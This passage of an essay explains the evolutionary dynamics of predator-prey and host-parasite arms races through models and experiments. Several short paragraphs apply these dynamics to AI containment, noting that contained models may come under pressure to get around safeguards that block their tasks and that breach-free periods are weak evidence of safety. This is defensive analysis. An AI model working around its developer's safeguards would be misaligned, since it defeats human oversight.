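If the prey become faster by a tenth of a standard deviation, $p$ falls by about 2.8 percentage points when the sides are level, but by only about 1 point when the predators are two standard deviations ahead. The leader is under less pressure to improve because it already usually wins. The side that is behind is also under less pressure, because a slightly faster rabbit still loses to a much faster fox. McLean and colleagues describe prey in this position as reproducing until a predator happens to find them, so that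 their lifespan is mostly luck. Some garter snakes have escaped their race with poisonous newts, which is an extreme case of this loss of mutual pressure.

The slope is the same for both sides at any given gap, so it slows the race without favouring either. The balance described in the first model can stop the gap from widening. Suppose the predators are pulling ahead. As $p$ rises, they eat better and hunger causes a smaller share of their deaths, which reduces the pressure on them. Attacks cause a larger share of prey deaths, which increases the pressure on the prey. Eventually the prey may gain speed as quickly as the predators do, and from then on the gap and the success rate stay the same. Both species keep getting faster, because nothing in the model makes speed costly. A time-shift test would show directional escalation, with the same success rate all along the diagonal.

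The success rate at which this happens is easy to estimate if equal pressure makes both sides improve equally fast. Setting the two sides of the earlier inequality equal gives

$$p^* = \frac{1}{a}\sqrt{b\,\frac{N_x}{N_y}\,\frac{\mu_x}{\mu_y}}$$

Below $p^*$ the predators are under more pressure and $p$ rises, while above it the prey are under more pressure and $p$ falls. McLean and colleagues' own numerical analysis compares changes over the same absolute time, which brings in the animals' different lifespans, so its exact values differ from these. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$ and equal background death rates, the simple formula gives:

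| Prey per predator | Success rate where the contest settles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 or more | approaches 1 |

In the table, going from equal numbers to ten times as many prey per predator brings the success rate close to 1, but going to a tenth as many only lowers it to 0.10. McLean and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their full model, where predators often came to win nearly every encounter but prey never did.

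This is because the predators' risk of starving rises without limit as $p$ approaches 0, while the prey's risk of dying from an attack rises only to $aN_y/N_x$ as $p$ approaches 1. When $p$ is near 0, any predator that does slightly better therefore has a large advantage. The prey's risk is small even at its highest if predators are rare, and prey that lose every encounter may still die mostly of other causes. In the example above, with ten prey per predator, attacks would cause only one prey death in eleven even if they never failed.

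An abundant prey species can therefore tolerate a predator's success rate near 1. A defender that must prevent every loss could not, and nothing in the model would protect it. Selection on the prey responds to deaths across the whole population and stops lowering the success rate once other causes of death matter more.

It is unclear how well this matches nature. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a wide margin, yet most recorded hunts fail. One possible explanation is that predators are hardy. With $b = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, the model's success rate settles at about 0.32 even with ten prey per predator. McLean and colleagues point to studies of food webs in which the traits animals use to find and catch food typically evolve much faster than those that protect them from being eaten. These findings count against the life-dinner principle as a general rule, but they do not establish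 that the rarity of predators causes the difference.

The models also omit several factors that could change the result. They assume that improvements have no drawbacks, but Zu, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions*, found that when improvements do have drawbacks, the contest can settle or cycle. Predators in the models choose prey at random, whereas real predators often choose the young, the old and the sick, some of which would have died before breeding anyway. A predator that fails may also attack again sooner. McLean and colleagues suspect that persistent but unsuccessful predators would affect prey much as more predators would, which would restore some of the pressure on prey to improve, but they have not modelled this.

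### When better defences do not provoke better attacks

In a 1986 paper, Abrams went further than the life-dinner principle and questioned the arms-race analogy itself. Under that analogy, a better defence gives attackers more reason to improve. Abrams argued that each side can respond to the other in many ways, of which mutual escalation is only one.

One reason is that a better defence can increase the number of targets. Suppose each predator attacks ten times a week and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so it catches four prey a week. A new defence then halves the success rate to 20 per cent. If enough additional prey survive for each predator to find twice as many, it attacks twenty times a week and still catches four. It is no hungrier than before, so it is under no more pressure to hunt better. Someone who looked only at the success rate would see the defender pulling ahead and might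 wrongly expect the predators to improve in response.

Some defences, such as gathering in groups, can make individual prey safer even though attacks succeed more often. McLean and colleagues cite a 1984 argument that such a defence rules out an arms race. The number of encounters and the success rate of attacks therefore have to be recorded separately, before and after a defence changes.

The pressure on predators also changes when the prey can hurt them. Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr. argued in 1999 that predators and prey are unlikely to coevolve unless the prey are dangerous. A predator that bites into a lethally poisonous animal risks its life rather than just its dinner, so the two sides face similar penalties and the life-dinner asymmetry shrinks or disappears. A defence that punishes failed attacks may therefore protect the defender in the short term but also give the attacker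 a strong reason to improve, unless the attacker can simply avoid the encounter.

Predators often do walk away. *Predators risk injury too* models predators that can adjust how boldly they hunt. Bolder predators are more likely to catch their prey but also to get hurt. For a given level of boldness, prey become more watchful when predators are more abundant, more lethal or easier to run into. Both sides are adjusting their behaviour, which can happen within minutes and requires no new ability.

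Humphreys and Ruxton built their "dicey dinner" model on such a choice. A predator chases its prey to a fork in the path. One branch is safe, and the predator will always follow along it and catch the prey with probability $C_s$. The other is risky, perhaps because of loose ground or a strong current. Prey that take the risky branch die by accident with probability $C_a$, and if the predator follows, it also has an independent chance $C_p$ of catching them. A predator that follows gets to eat the prey whether it catches them or they die by accident, so its chance of a meal is

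$$C_a + C_p - C_a C_p$$

The last term avoids counting the same death twice. If a meal raises the predator's fitness by $B$ and the risk of injury from following lowers it by $Q$, the predator should give up whenever its chance of getting the meal is less than $Q/B$.

Suppose $C_s = 0.5$, $C_a = 0.1$ and $C_p = 0.4$. If the expected harm from injury is half the value of a meal, the predator should give up, and the prey's chance of dying falls from 0.5 on the safe branch to 0.1 on the risky one. If the expected harm is only three tenths of the value of a meal, the predator should follow. The prey should still choose the risky branch, but this lowers its chance of dying only from 0.5 to 0.46.

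Both animals in this example are doing the best they can, and neither has fallen behind in an arms race. A biologist who recorded only outcomes would find a success rate of zero for a predator that could have had a meal 46 per cent of the time. Humphreys and Ruxton regard telling unwilling predators from unable ones as the main empirical challenge. One way to do this is to change only the danger, for example by making the footing firmer, and see whether predators that used to give up now continue the chase.

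Deterrence, unlike resistance, can fail even when the attacker has not improved. A threat of injury stops working once the prize is valuable enough or the attacker no longer minds the injury, while a wall that the attacker cannot climb still holds in both cases.

The rare-enemy argument strengthens the dicey dinner argument. If there are ten prey per predator, each predator is in ten times as many chases as each prey animal. McLean and colleagues point out that small risks therefore add up faster for the predator, so it should accept less danger in any one chase. Being rare gives predators more reason both to improve their hunting and to abandon a dangerous hunt.

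### What to find out about a contest

Three sets of facts are enough for a first comparison of the pressure on each side.

1. What does a failure cost each side? On the attacker's side, count any injury or penalty as well as the missed prize, and find out whether it has other sources of the same prize.
2. How often does each individual have an encounter? The total number of attacks is not enough, because a thousand attacks on one defender and one attack on each of a thousand defenders put very different pressure on a defender.
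3. What else causes losses on each side? If most of a side's losses have nothing to do with the contest, improving at the contest will not help it much.

Together these give the share of each side's losses that comes from the contest. Suppose card fraud accounts for 5 per cent of a bank's losses, while 90 per cent of the fraud gangs that disband do so because their frauds stopped working. By this measure, the gangs are under about eighteen times as much pressure as the bank. Under the life-dinner principle, we would expect the bank to be under more pressure, since a successful fraud costs it money, while a failed one may waste only an afternoon of a gang's time.

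A bank can prepare for a rare disaster it has never suffered, whereas selection among rabbits reflects only deaths that have already happened. For a defender with foresight, the comparison therefore includes expected losses, each weighted by its size and probability, and one catastrophic breach every twenty years may outweigh a thousand petty thefts. The rare-enemy principle still applies to a defender that decides what to fix only from its past losses.

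For a developer that contains an AI, the corresponding records are its reasons for replacing safeguards and for discarding or retraining models. If the developer replaced nearly every safeguard because it slowed users down, and hardly any because a model got past it, the safeguards have been under little pressure to become harder to beat. If models regularly score worse because a safeguard keeps them from finishing tasks, they are under pressure to get around it, even if nobody intended that.

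## Comparing how fast and how far each side can still change

A side under strong pressure to improve can still lose, because selection can only spread variants that exist. How quickly useful variants appear and take over depends on generation length, population size, the supply of new variants and the strength of selection. But even a large, fast-breeding population cannot improve if none of the changes available to it would help. An attacker can therefore change quickly without being able to change much, or the reverse.

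### What speed is worth

Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, analysed a contest between an attacker and a defender that each have two forms. The attacker wins when the forms match and the defender wins when they don't, so the losing side can always recover by switching forms. A switch starts with one mutant, whose descendants then replace the rest of that side's population.

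If mutants are rare and selection is strong, the attacker stays ahead for as long as the defender takes to switch, and stays behind for as long as its own switch takes. Call the average delays $T_d$ for the defender and $T_a$ for the attacker. Over a long period, the attack success rate is then

$$p = \frac{T_d}{T_d + T_a}$$

If a defender takes 60 days to answer each new attack and the attacker takes 20 days to answer each new defence, the defender is behind 75 per cent of the time. Cutting the defender's delay to 30 days reduces that to 60 per cent.

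In small populations luck matters more, because a harmful mutant occasionally spreads and a useful one often disappears. Suppose both populations have $N$ members and the winning form has a reproductive advantage of $w$. The formula that Veller and colleagues derived then gives

$$p = \frac{1+\gamma r}{(1+\gamma)(1+r)}, \qquad \gamma = (1+w)^{N-1}$$

where $r$ is the number of mutants that arise among the attackers for each one that arises among the defenders. An attacker with twice the mutation rate and generations a fifth as long has $r = 10$. The table uses an advantage of 5 per cent.

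| Attacker mutants per defender mutant | $p$ in populations of 50 | $p$ in populations of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A short trial can miss a difference in the supply of mutants. In simulations by Veller and colleagues, a higher mutation rate made no difference over the first 50 generations but a large one after 50,000. Early on, selection works mostly on variants already present. Shorter generations, stronger selection and a larger population gave an advantage in both periods.

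The side that changes more slowly sometimes has the advantage. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Both partners may gain from dividing up a job, but each does better if the other takes the harder part. In some games of this kind, giving way is better than a clash, and the faster-evolving partner gives way first. Veller and colleagues found that the effect depends on the payoffs and the time scale. Where it occurs in the long run, it comes from weaker selection or a smaller population, while mutation rates and generation times hardly matter.

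Research has found that when one side's success is the other's failure, evolving faster helps, whatever makes it faster. The Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving side can gain more, is a result about cooperation, so it isn't a reason for a defender in a contest to update safeguards slowly.

### When the attacker has no answer

Real opponents cannot always recover with one mutation. In *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, Koskella and Brockhurst (2014) count one cycle as bacteria evolving resistance and a virus then evolving to overcome it. By that count, early laboratory contests between viruses and *Escherichia coli* B, a standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium, lasted only between half a cycle and one and a half cycles.

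Half a cycle means that the bacteria became resistant and the virus never evolved to infect them. *The Coevolutionary Process and the Red Queen's Race* describes a contest with a virus called T7 that went further. Resistant bacteria appeared first, then a mutant virus that could infect both these and the original bacteria, and then bacteria that resisted both viruses. T7 never evolved to infect this last group.

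Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin attributed this to bacteria having more ways to evolve resistance than viruses have to overcome it. Many different mutations in the bacteria can alter or remove the surface molecule that a virus attaches to, but far fewer mutations in the virus let it attach to the altered molecule or a different one.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the asymmetry can matter. Suppose there are 100 million bacteria, any of 100 mutations would make a cell resistant, and each mutation arises once in a billion cell divisions. About ten resistant cells then appear every generation. Suppose also that there are a billion viruses, and that any given mutation arises once in ten million copies.

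- If one specific mutation lets the virus attach again, about 100 viruses in each generation have it.
- If the virus needs two specific mutations, and a virus with only one of them leaves no offspring, both must arise in the same copying. That happens about once in 100,000 generations.
- If the first mutation already helps a little, viruses that carry it multiply, and the second mutation soon arises among them.

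Making the virus population ten times as large only shortens the wait in the second case to 10,000 generations. So the number of changes needed at once, and whether a partial change helps, can matter far more than speed.

A contest can continue despite Lenski and Levin's asymmetry. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus, the classic case of escalation, kept coevolving through experiments of about 450 bacterial generations. Koskella and Brockhurst report the same imbalance in this pair: the bacteria can acquire broad resistance with a single mutation, while the virus seems to need several, which it apparently acquires one at a time, as in the third case above. Viruses also tend to have shorter generations and larger populations than their hosts, which may offset some of the disadvantage. *E. coli* can also sustain a longer contest. It was still in an arms race with a virus called Qβ after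 54 days, or about 164 viral generations, according to *Ongoing phenotypic and genomic changes in experimental coevolution of RNA bacteriophage Qβ*.

The early contests may have been short because of the organisms involved. *E. coli* B had spent many years in laboratories and has defects in a surface molecule to which several of the viruses attach. The viruses had also been growing on that strain for many cycles before laboratories could store them frozen, which may have specialized them too narrowly. Researchers had isolated the *Pseudomonas* much more recently, from a sugar beet leaf. Koskella and Brockhurst offer this explanation only as a possibility, and they call for tests on more kinds of bacteria.

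An experiment with the virus lambda shows how a contest that seems finished can restart. Lambda normally attaches to a surface protein called LamB. A long arms race with *E. coli* B began only after the virus evolved to attach to a different protein, OmpF. Someone tracking only changes to LamB and how well the virus binds to it would have concluded that the virus could not adapt further.

### Escape in one large step

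The size of each available change also matters. Garter snakes seem to have escaped their arms race with poisonous newts at four localities, and Hanifin and colleagues suggest that mutations with large effects allowed them to do so.

The newts' poison blocks sodium channels, the pores through which nerve and muscle cells pass their signals. A few changes in the channel protein stop the poison from binding, and a single change can be enough for extreme resistance. Some snake populations can tolerate 10 to 1,000 times as much of the poison as related species can.

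A large step can end a race that small steps would prolong. Suppose snakes and newts start level on a single scale, as in the contest between running speeds. A mutation that puts the snakes three standard deviations ahead immediately raises their success rate from 0.50 to 0.98, and most of the selection pressure on the newts disappears. If the snakes covered the same distance in ten steps, the newts would be under strong pressure during the first few and could respond to each.

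The newts probably cannot change in such large steps. Hague and colleagues note that nobody has found the genes behind the newts' poison, but making a similar poison, saxitoxin, involves up to 26 genes. The newts at the four escape localities had not reached a physical limit, because Hanifin and colleagues found much more poisonous newts at Benton in Oregon. Either the local newts lacked the variants they needed, or the pressure on them disappeared before those variants could spread. A particular population may therefore be unable to reach what its species has achieved elsewhere.

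Hague and colleagues compared 169 snakes and 138 newts from nine sites in Washington and Oregon. The snakes were somewhat ahead on average at every site, but no site was fully mismatched. The newts' poison was the only significant predictor of the snakes' resistance and accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in resistance between sites.

The newts' poison did not depend on the snakes in the same way. How the newt populations were related to one another predicted it best, accounting for about 82 per cent of the variation. Along the 611-kilometre route, the midpoint of the change from mild to poisonous newts was only 19 kilometres from the midpoint of the change in their overall genetic make-up. For the snakes, the midpoints for resistance and overall genetic make-up were 310 kilometres apart.

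The snakes seem to have adapted to the local newts, while the newts' poison mostly reflects where populations spread and interbred. If many genes each add a little poison, newts arriving from less poisonous populations may keep diluting the local combination. Climate also changes along the route, so its effect is hard to separate from that of ancestry, and the study covered only nine sites. Still, the result suggests that matched abilities are weak evidence that both sides adapt equally well. Snakes and newts are similarly armed across the region, even though the newts apparently respond much less to the snakes than the snakes do to them.

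Newcomers can also speed up adaptation by bringing in useful variants. In the bacterial experiments that Koskella and Brockhurst reviewed, migration between populations accelerated coevolution when less than about 1 per cent of individuals moved per generation. Above about 10 per cent, the populations became so alike that the benefit largely disappeared.

### What makes one side die out

A virus that has stopped evolving can still survive. *Coevolution in Model Ecosystems with Escherichia coli and Coliphage Lambda-virulent* (Spanakis, 1981) found that resistant bacteria reduced the number of viruses but did not eliminate them, and that the two could coexist indefinitely.

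Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, studied when viruses do die out by growing *P. fluorescens* and its virus in 24 cultures. Half had rich broth, and half had broth diluted a hundredfold. Within each half, they shook some cultures regularly and left the others still. Every two days they moved 1 per cent of each culture into fresh broth, for twenty transfers.

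| Conditions | Virus populations that died out, of six |
|---|---|
| Poor broth, shaken | 6 |
| Poor broth, still | 3 |
| Rich broth, shaken | 3 |
| Rich broth, still | 1 |

The bacteria survived in every culture. Wright and colleagues had expected the virus to die out most often in rich, shaken broth, where the two sides coevolve fastest. Shaking did increase the virus's risk of extinction, but rich broth reduced it. They attribute this to the smaller populations in poor broth, which produce fewer mutations. Having fewer mutations hurts the virus more because it needs several to overcome one in the bacteria.

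An earlier experiment on the same pair found the opposite. Viruses died out in two of the eight richest cultures and in none of the moderately poor ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that both extremes are dangerous for the virus, because it needs new mutations faster in rich conditions and gets fewer of them in very poor ones. Their own design also favours extinction in poor broth, because taking 1 per cent of a smaller population loses more variants by chance.

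Some viruses survived in the poor broth. Shortly before the usual time of extinction, the bacteria were highly resistant whether or not the virus later died out. Where the virus survived, highly susceptible bacteria had become common again. The surviving viruses apparently did not evolve the ability to infect resistant bacteria, and lasted because susceptible ones returned.

A second demand can also use up a side's capacity to adapt. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which viruses coped with slowly rising temperatures when their host bacteria could not evolve, but died out when the bacteria evolved too.

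### A defence that is easy to beat one clone at a time

CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that stores short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, and destroys DNA that matches them. It reverses Lenski and Levin's asymmetry, because the bacterium now needs a specific match, while the virus can get past a spacer with a single mutation in the matching stretch. Experiments in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system* (van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues, 2016) suggest that CRISPR can still be the stronger defence. The virus died out within five days against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with working CRISPR, but it survived in all six cultures for the full 30 days against bacteria whose CRISPR the researchers had disabled, and which evolved altered surfaces instead.

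The variety of spacers explained the difference. Van Houte and colleagues exposed 48 immune clones to the virus, singly and in mixtures, always alongside bacteria with an altered surface. In 43 of the 48 single-clone cultures, viruses that could overcome the clone's immunity appeared within two days. The researchers detected no such viruses in mixtures of 24 or 48 clones.

Suppose the viruses from one infected cell reach 30 other CRISPR-immune cells in a population divided equally among $n$ clones. A virus that can infect only one clone then infects $30/n$ new cells on average. That is five cells with six clones, so the virus spreads, but only about 0.6 with 48 clones, so it dies out. A virus that could infect two of the 48 clones would infect 1.25 cells on average and could spread, but it would need two mutations, and the second is unlikely to arise in time when few viruses survive. These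 numbers are invented, but *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* reports a similar threshold in simulations, with extinction likely above a certain spacer diversity and unlikely below it.

A large mixture might also do well because it is more likely to contain a clone that the virus cannot overcome. The virus never overcame five of the 48 clones, and three of those five had several spacers against it. Van Houte and colleagues therefore compared each mixture with its own best clone grown separately. In competition with the altered-surface bacteria, the mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50 per cent over that clone, so having a strong clone in the mixture does not explain the whole benefit.

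Diversity did not help the bacteria against a virus carrying a gene that disables CRISPR itself. The virus persisted whether the bacteria had one set of spacers or 48. Diversity among the viruses may also matter. In *The effect of phage genetic diversity on bacterial resistance evolution*, Broniewski, Meaden and colleagues (2020) found that fewer bacterial populations evolved CRISPR immunity when the viruses were genetically diverse.

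### Telling a pause from a permanent win

A victory can also lapse without the loser improving. *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures* (Watson, Capria and colleagues, 2024) used the same bacterium and virus. Two days after a large dose of virus, the average population contained about 16,000 different combinations of spacers, enough to cover all 5,377 sites on the virus that CRISPR could target. The virus died out, and it died out again when the researchers added more on day 5. When they added it on day 10, it persisted until the experiment ended on day 30.

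A test on day 5 would have supported a confident but wrong forecast for day 10, when only about a quarter of the bacteria still had CRISPR immunity. Bacteria with altered surfaces had replaced many of the rest, and the virus could live on the susceptible ones among them. The virus had not evolved a new way to infect the bacteria, since the one added was the original. The bacteria were also still diverse, with thousands of spacer combinations, and 24 clones had been enough in the earlier experiment.

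Several observations suggest that a side is running out of options:

- Its improvements become smaller while the pressure on it stays high. In *P. fluorescens* and its virus, escalation slowed after about 250 bacterial generations.
- A wide search finds no variant that beats the current opponent. Van Houte and colleagues ran such a search when they tested every virus sample against all 48 clones.
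- Its population is shrinking, which reduces the supply of new variants.
- It survives only on weak opponents, as the viruses in poor broth did.

The first sign counts only if the side is losing, since a side that nearly always wins has little reason to improve.

An unsuccessful search for ways to beat the defence is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If one variant in 1,000 could beat the defence, a test of 3,000 random variants would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time, even though a population of a million would contain about 1,000. A quiet period is similarly weak evidence that breakthroughs have stopped. If they come once in 100 days on average, the chance of seeing none is about 74 per cent over 30 days and about 5 per cent over 300 days.

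These calculations also assume that the supply of variants stays the same. A sealed laboratory culture comes close to this, because no new viruses or bacteria can enter. *Dynamics of immune memory and learning in bacterial communities* notes that bacteria and viruses coexist in nature over extremely long periods, so an extinction in a flask is a poor guide to open water or soil. Bacteria can also acquire whole defence systems from other bacteria, which *Evolution of antivirus defense in prokaryotes depending on the environmental virus prevalence* describes as a main way these systems spread.

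A contained AI can also gain abilities from outside the contest, for instance when its developer replaces it with a model trained for other purposes. A year without a breach by the old model is then little evidence that the safeguard will hold against the new one. The developer has to restart the count of days without a breach after any change to the model or its tools and, as the day 10 result shows, after any change to the safeguard.

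## Working out what each improvement costs and how widely it works

A better variant may fail to spread because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The growth, speed or usefulness lost to a defence is called the cost of resistance. Attackers' improvements have drawbacks too. In many of the experiments that Dennehy reviewed, viruses that could infect a wider range of bacteria did less well in other ways.

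Most experiments also found that resistance to viruses puts bacteria at a disadvantage in other ways, and some of the exceptions may be misleading. The bacterium *Pseudomonas phaseolicola* becomes resistant to a virus called Φ6 by losing the hair-like filaments to which the virus attaches. The loss does it no harm in a flask, but in nature it uses the filaments to hold on to leaves. Researchers should therefore measure a defence's drawbacks under the conditions in which it has to work.

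### How costs limit a defence

Suppose a perfect defence reduces an animal's offspring by 10 per cent, and that a successful attack kills an undefended animal before it breeds. The defence is worth having only while an undefended animal's risk of dying this way is above 10 per cent. As the defence spreads, attackers find fewer victims and become rarer, so the risk falls. At 10 per cent, both kinds of animal have the same number of offspring on average, and the defence stops spreading. If the defence reduced offspring by only 2 per cent, it would spread until the risk fell to 2 per cent. This assumes that the attackers depend on these victims. Attackers that live mostly on something else would not become rarer, and the defence could spread to every animal.

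When both sides pay for their abilities, costs can stop an arms race altogether. In the model of running speeds by McLean and colleagues, predators and prey kept getting faster because speed cost them nothing. The following example, with invented numbers, adds a cost. An attacker has ability $y$ and a defender has ability $x$, and the attack success rate follows the same formula as in the speed model:

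$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The attacker gains $10p$ and spends $y^2/2$ on its ability. The defender loses $10p$ and spends $cx^2/2$ on defence, so a higher $c$ makes defence more expensive.

Because the costs depend on the square of ability, each step costs more than the one before. When the two sides are level, an extra 0.1 of ability changes $p$ by about 0.028, which is worth 0.28. That step costs the attacker about 0.1 if its ability is 1, so it should continue. At an ability of 2.8 the step costs about 0.28, and there is nothing more to gain. In general, the contest settles where the next small step costs each side exactly what it brings in:

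$$\frac{10\,e^{-(y-x)^2/4}}{2\sqrt{\pi}} = y = cx$$

| Cost factor $c$ | Attacker's ability | Defender's ability | $p$ | Defender's losses to attacks | Defender's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

All three rows describe stable equilibria, but the attacker wins half the encounters in the first row and more than three quarters in the second, so stability alone does not protect the defender.

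The defender's total loss hardly changes between rows, from about 9.0 in the first to 8.7 in the last, because a defender that faces higher costs spends less on defence and loses more to attacks. A defender that cares only about the total therefore has little reason to prefer one row to another, but one that cannot tolerate a successful attack has a strong reason to look for a cheaper defence.

The route to the equilibrium can also mislead an observer. Suppose $c = 2$, both sides start with no ability, and each improves at a rate proportional to what it would gain. The defender's ability rises to about 1.2, then falls to 1.1. It falls because the attacker has pulled ahead, so each bit of defence now stops fewer attacks and is no longer worth the effort. The defender hasn't lost skill or run out of variants.

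In the first row, both sides would be better off if neither had any ability, because the attacker would still win half of the encounters and each side would save 4.0. But either side could then gain by improving alone, so the race would start again.

### General and specific defences

In the example, ability is a single number, so a better defence works better against every attacker, but many real defences work against only some attackers. Biologists describe this difference with two models of which attackers can beat which defenders.

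The gene-for-gene model comes from Harold Flor's experiments on flax and flax rust, a fungus that infects it. *Epidemiological and Evolutionary Outcomes in Gene-for-Gene and Matching Allele Models* (Thrall, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) explains that a resistance gene lets the plant recognize a particular component of the fungus and start an immune response. A fungus that has lost or altered that component goes unrecognized and can infect the plant. If the plant has several resistance genes, the fungus has to evade all of them, because recognition by any one is enough to stop it. In the table, 1 means the attacker wins and 0 means the defender wins.

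**Gene-for-gene**

| | Evades neither gene | Evades gene 1 | Evades gene 2 | Evades both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance genes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gene 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gene 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Genes 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each gene on its own is a fairly specific defence, but a plant with both resists everything that a plant with one resists, and more. Likewise, a fungus that evades both genes can infect every plant in the table, including those that resist a fungus evading only one. If extra genes had no drawbacks, each side would do best by collecting as many as possible, and the contest would escalate.

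In the matching-alleles model, recognition helps the attacker rather than the defender. The attacker succeeds only if its allele (its version of a gene) matches the defender's. Many viruses, for instance, must recognize a particular protein on a cell's surface before they can enter the cell.

**Matching alleles**

| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
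| Defender B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defender C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this table, a defender's success depends only on which attackers are common at the time, so no type is better than another and such contests tend to cycle. Suppose there are only types A and B, and 70 per cent of defenders are A. Attacker A beats 70 per cent of the defenders it meets and attacker B only 30 per cent, so A attackers spread. Once 80 per cent of attackers are A, A defenders lose 80 per cent of their encounters and B defenders lose 20 per cent, so B defenders become common. B attackers then become common too, and eventually the advantage returns to A.

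Song, Gokhale and colleagues (2015), in *Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size*, point out that with two types on each side and constant populations, this is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. They also worked out how long a cycle takes when populations can grow and shrink. For small swings around the balance point, it is

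$$T = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{b\,d}}$$

where $b$ is the defenders' birth rate and $d$ is the attackers' death rate. With $b = 1.5$ and $d = 1$ per month, a cycle lasts about five months. If one attacker type can also infect the other defender, even partially, a second rhythm appears on top of the first, and the result no longer looks like a regular wave. Irregular changes in a real contest are therefore compatible with fluctuating selection.

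Passwords and spam filters are everyday parallels. A stolen password opens only the account it matches, so changing it restores the defence at once. The old password could be safe again years later if thieves have stopped trying it. A spam filter is closer to the gene-for-gene model, because it accumulates rules and a message has to get past all of them. Old rules remain useful as long as anyone sends the spam they block.

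### Telling the two kinds apart

A developer or biologist can distinguish a gene-for-gene contest from a matching contest by testing many attackers against many defenders from the same period. A gene-for-gene contest gives a nested pattern, in which stronger types beat most of the opponents that weaker types beat, and others besides. In a matching contest, each attacker mainly beats the defenders it matches, so the wins fall along a diagonal when the results are arranged in a table. Dennehy cites an analysis of 37 studies of bacteria and viruses that found the nested pattern.

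The test needs many types, because a few chosen at random may fit either model. Thrall and colleagues describe 50 lines of groundsel, a common weed, with at least 14 distinct resistances to one mildew among them. They also caution that failing to find an attacker that beats every host doesn't rule out the gene-for-gene model. Such an attacker may be possible, but its wide range may reduce its fitness too much for it to persist.

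Many contests mix the two, and different defences against the same attack can lead to different contests. *Xanthomonas* bacteria inject proteins that switch on useful plant genes, such as those that export sugar. In some plants, the switch has changed so that the protein no longer fits, which follows the matching logic. Others have receptors that recognize the protein and start an immune response, as in gene-for-gene.

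Under matching alleles, variety persists even if no type costs more than another, because rare types have an advantage. Under gene-for-gene, the most resistant defenders and the most infective attackers would take over unless their abilities cost them something. In the two-type version by Song and colleagues, all types persist if resistance costs less than the greatest harm that infection can do. If it costs more, resistance disappears, and so does the attacker's ability to overcome it.

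Water fleas and the bacterium that sterilizes them seem to fit the matching model. Mud from a Belgian pond shows that the two fluctuated, and Thrall and colleagues cite breeding experiments that support matching alleles. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* reports that resistance has no apparent cost in these fleas and depends strongly on which flea meets which parasite. So a defender cannot assume that a contest without costs will escalate, because it may fluctuate indefinitely if the defences are specific.

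### Cycles from costs alone

Defences that work against all attackers can produce cycles, as specific defences do. Only about a dozen of the papers that Buckingham and Ashby surveyed modelled such general defences, and for a long time none of these models produced a cycle, until Best and colleagues showed that one could. In their model, parasites rank in the same order of infectivity against every host. Resistance lowers the host's birth rate, and more infectious parasites kill their hosts sooner. When resistance spreads, disease becomes rarer, and the protection is no longer worth the lost births. Hosts then lose their resistance, disease returns and the cycle repeats.

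Cycles occur in this model only if parasites keep some minimum ability to infect even the best-defended hosts. These cycles are regular, whereas Best and colleagues found that matching produced irregular swings that depended on chance. A defender could therefore predict the next turn more easily when costs drive the cycle.

The two-sided example can also cycle through a simpler mechanism. Suppose that $c = 1$, no ability can exceed 5, and the sides take turns choosing the best level against the opponent's current one. The outcome depends on how many resources both sides need to build their abilities.

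| Cost of ability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| As before ($y^2/2$ and $x^2/2$) | Both settle at 2.8 |
| Half as much | Escalation, collapse and a new start |
| A third as much | Both rise to the limit of 5 and stay there |

At half the cost, one side builds an ability of 2.0 and the other responds with 3.4. The first then raises its ability to 4.4, and the other goes to 5.0. Matching that would cost the first side 6.25, but it would win only half of the encounters, which is worth 5, so it does better to give up almost entirely. Its opponent can then reduce its own ability to 2.0, and the race restarts with the roles reversed. Over a full cycle, the attack success rate swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

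This cycle happens only if a side can drop an ability all at once. If both sides could change only in small steps, they would raise their abilities to the limit and stay there at a net loss, because a side that became slightly weaker would lose more from failed encounters than it gained from maintaining less ability.

*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) reports the same order in a fuller model, in which hosts can evolve to resist more parasites and parasites to infect more hosts. When costs were very high, both ranges stayed as narrow as possible. As costs fell, the contest first settled at an intermediate range or a lasting mixture of types, then cycled, and finally escalated to the broadest range the model allowed. Lowering the cost of improvements can therefore make a stable contest unstable.

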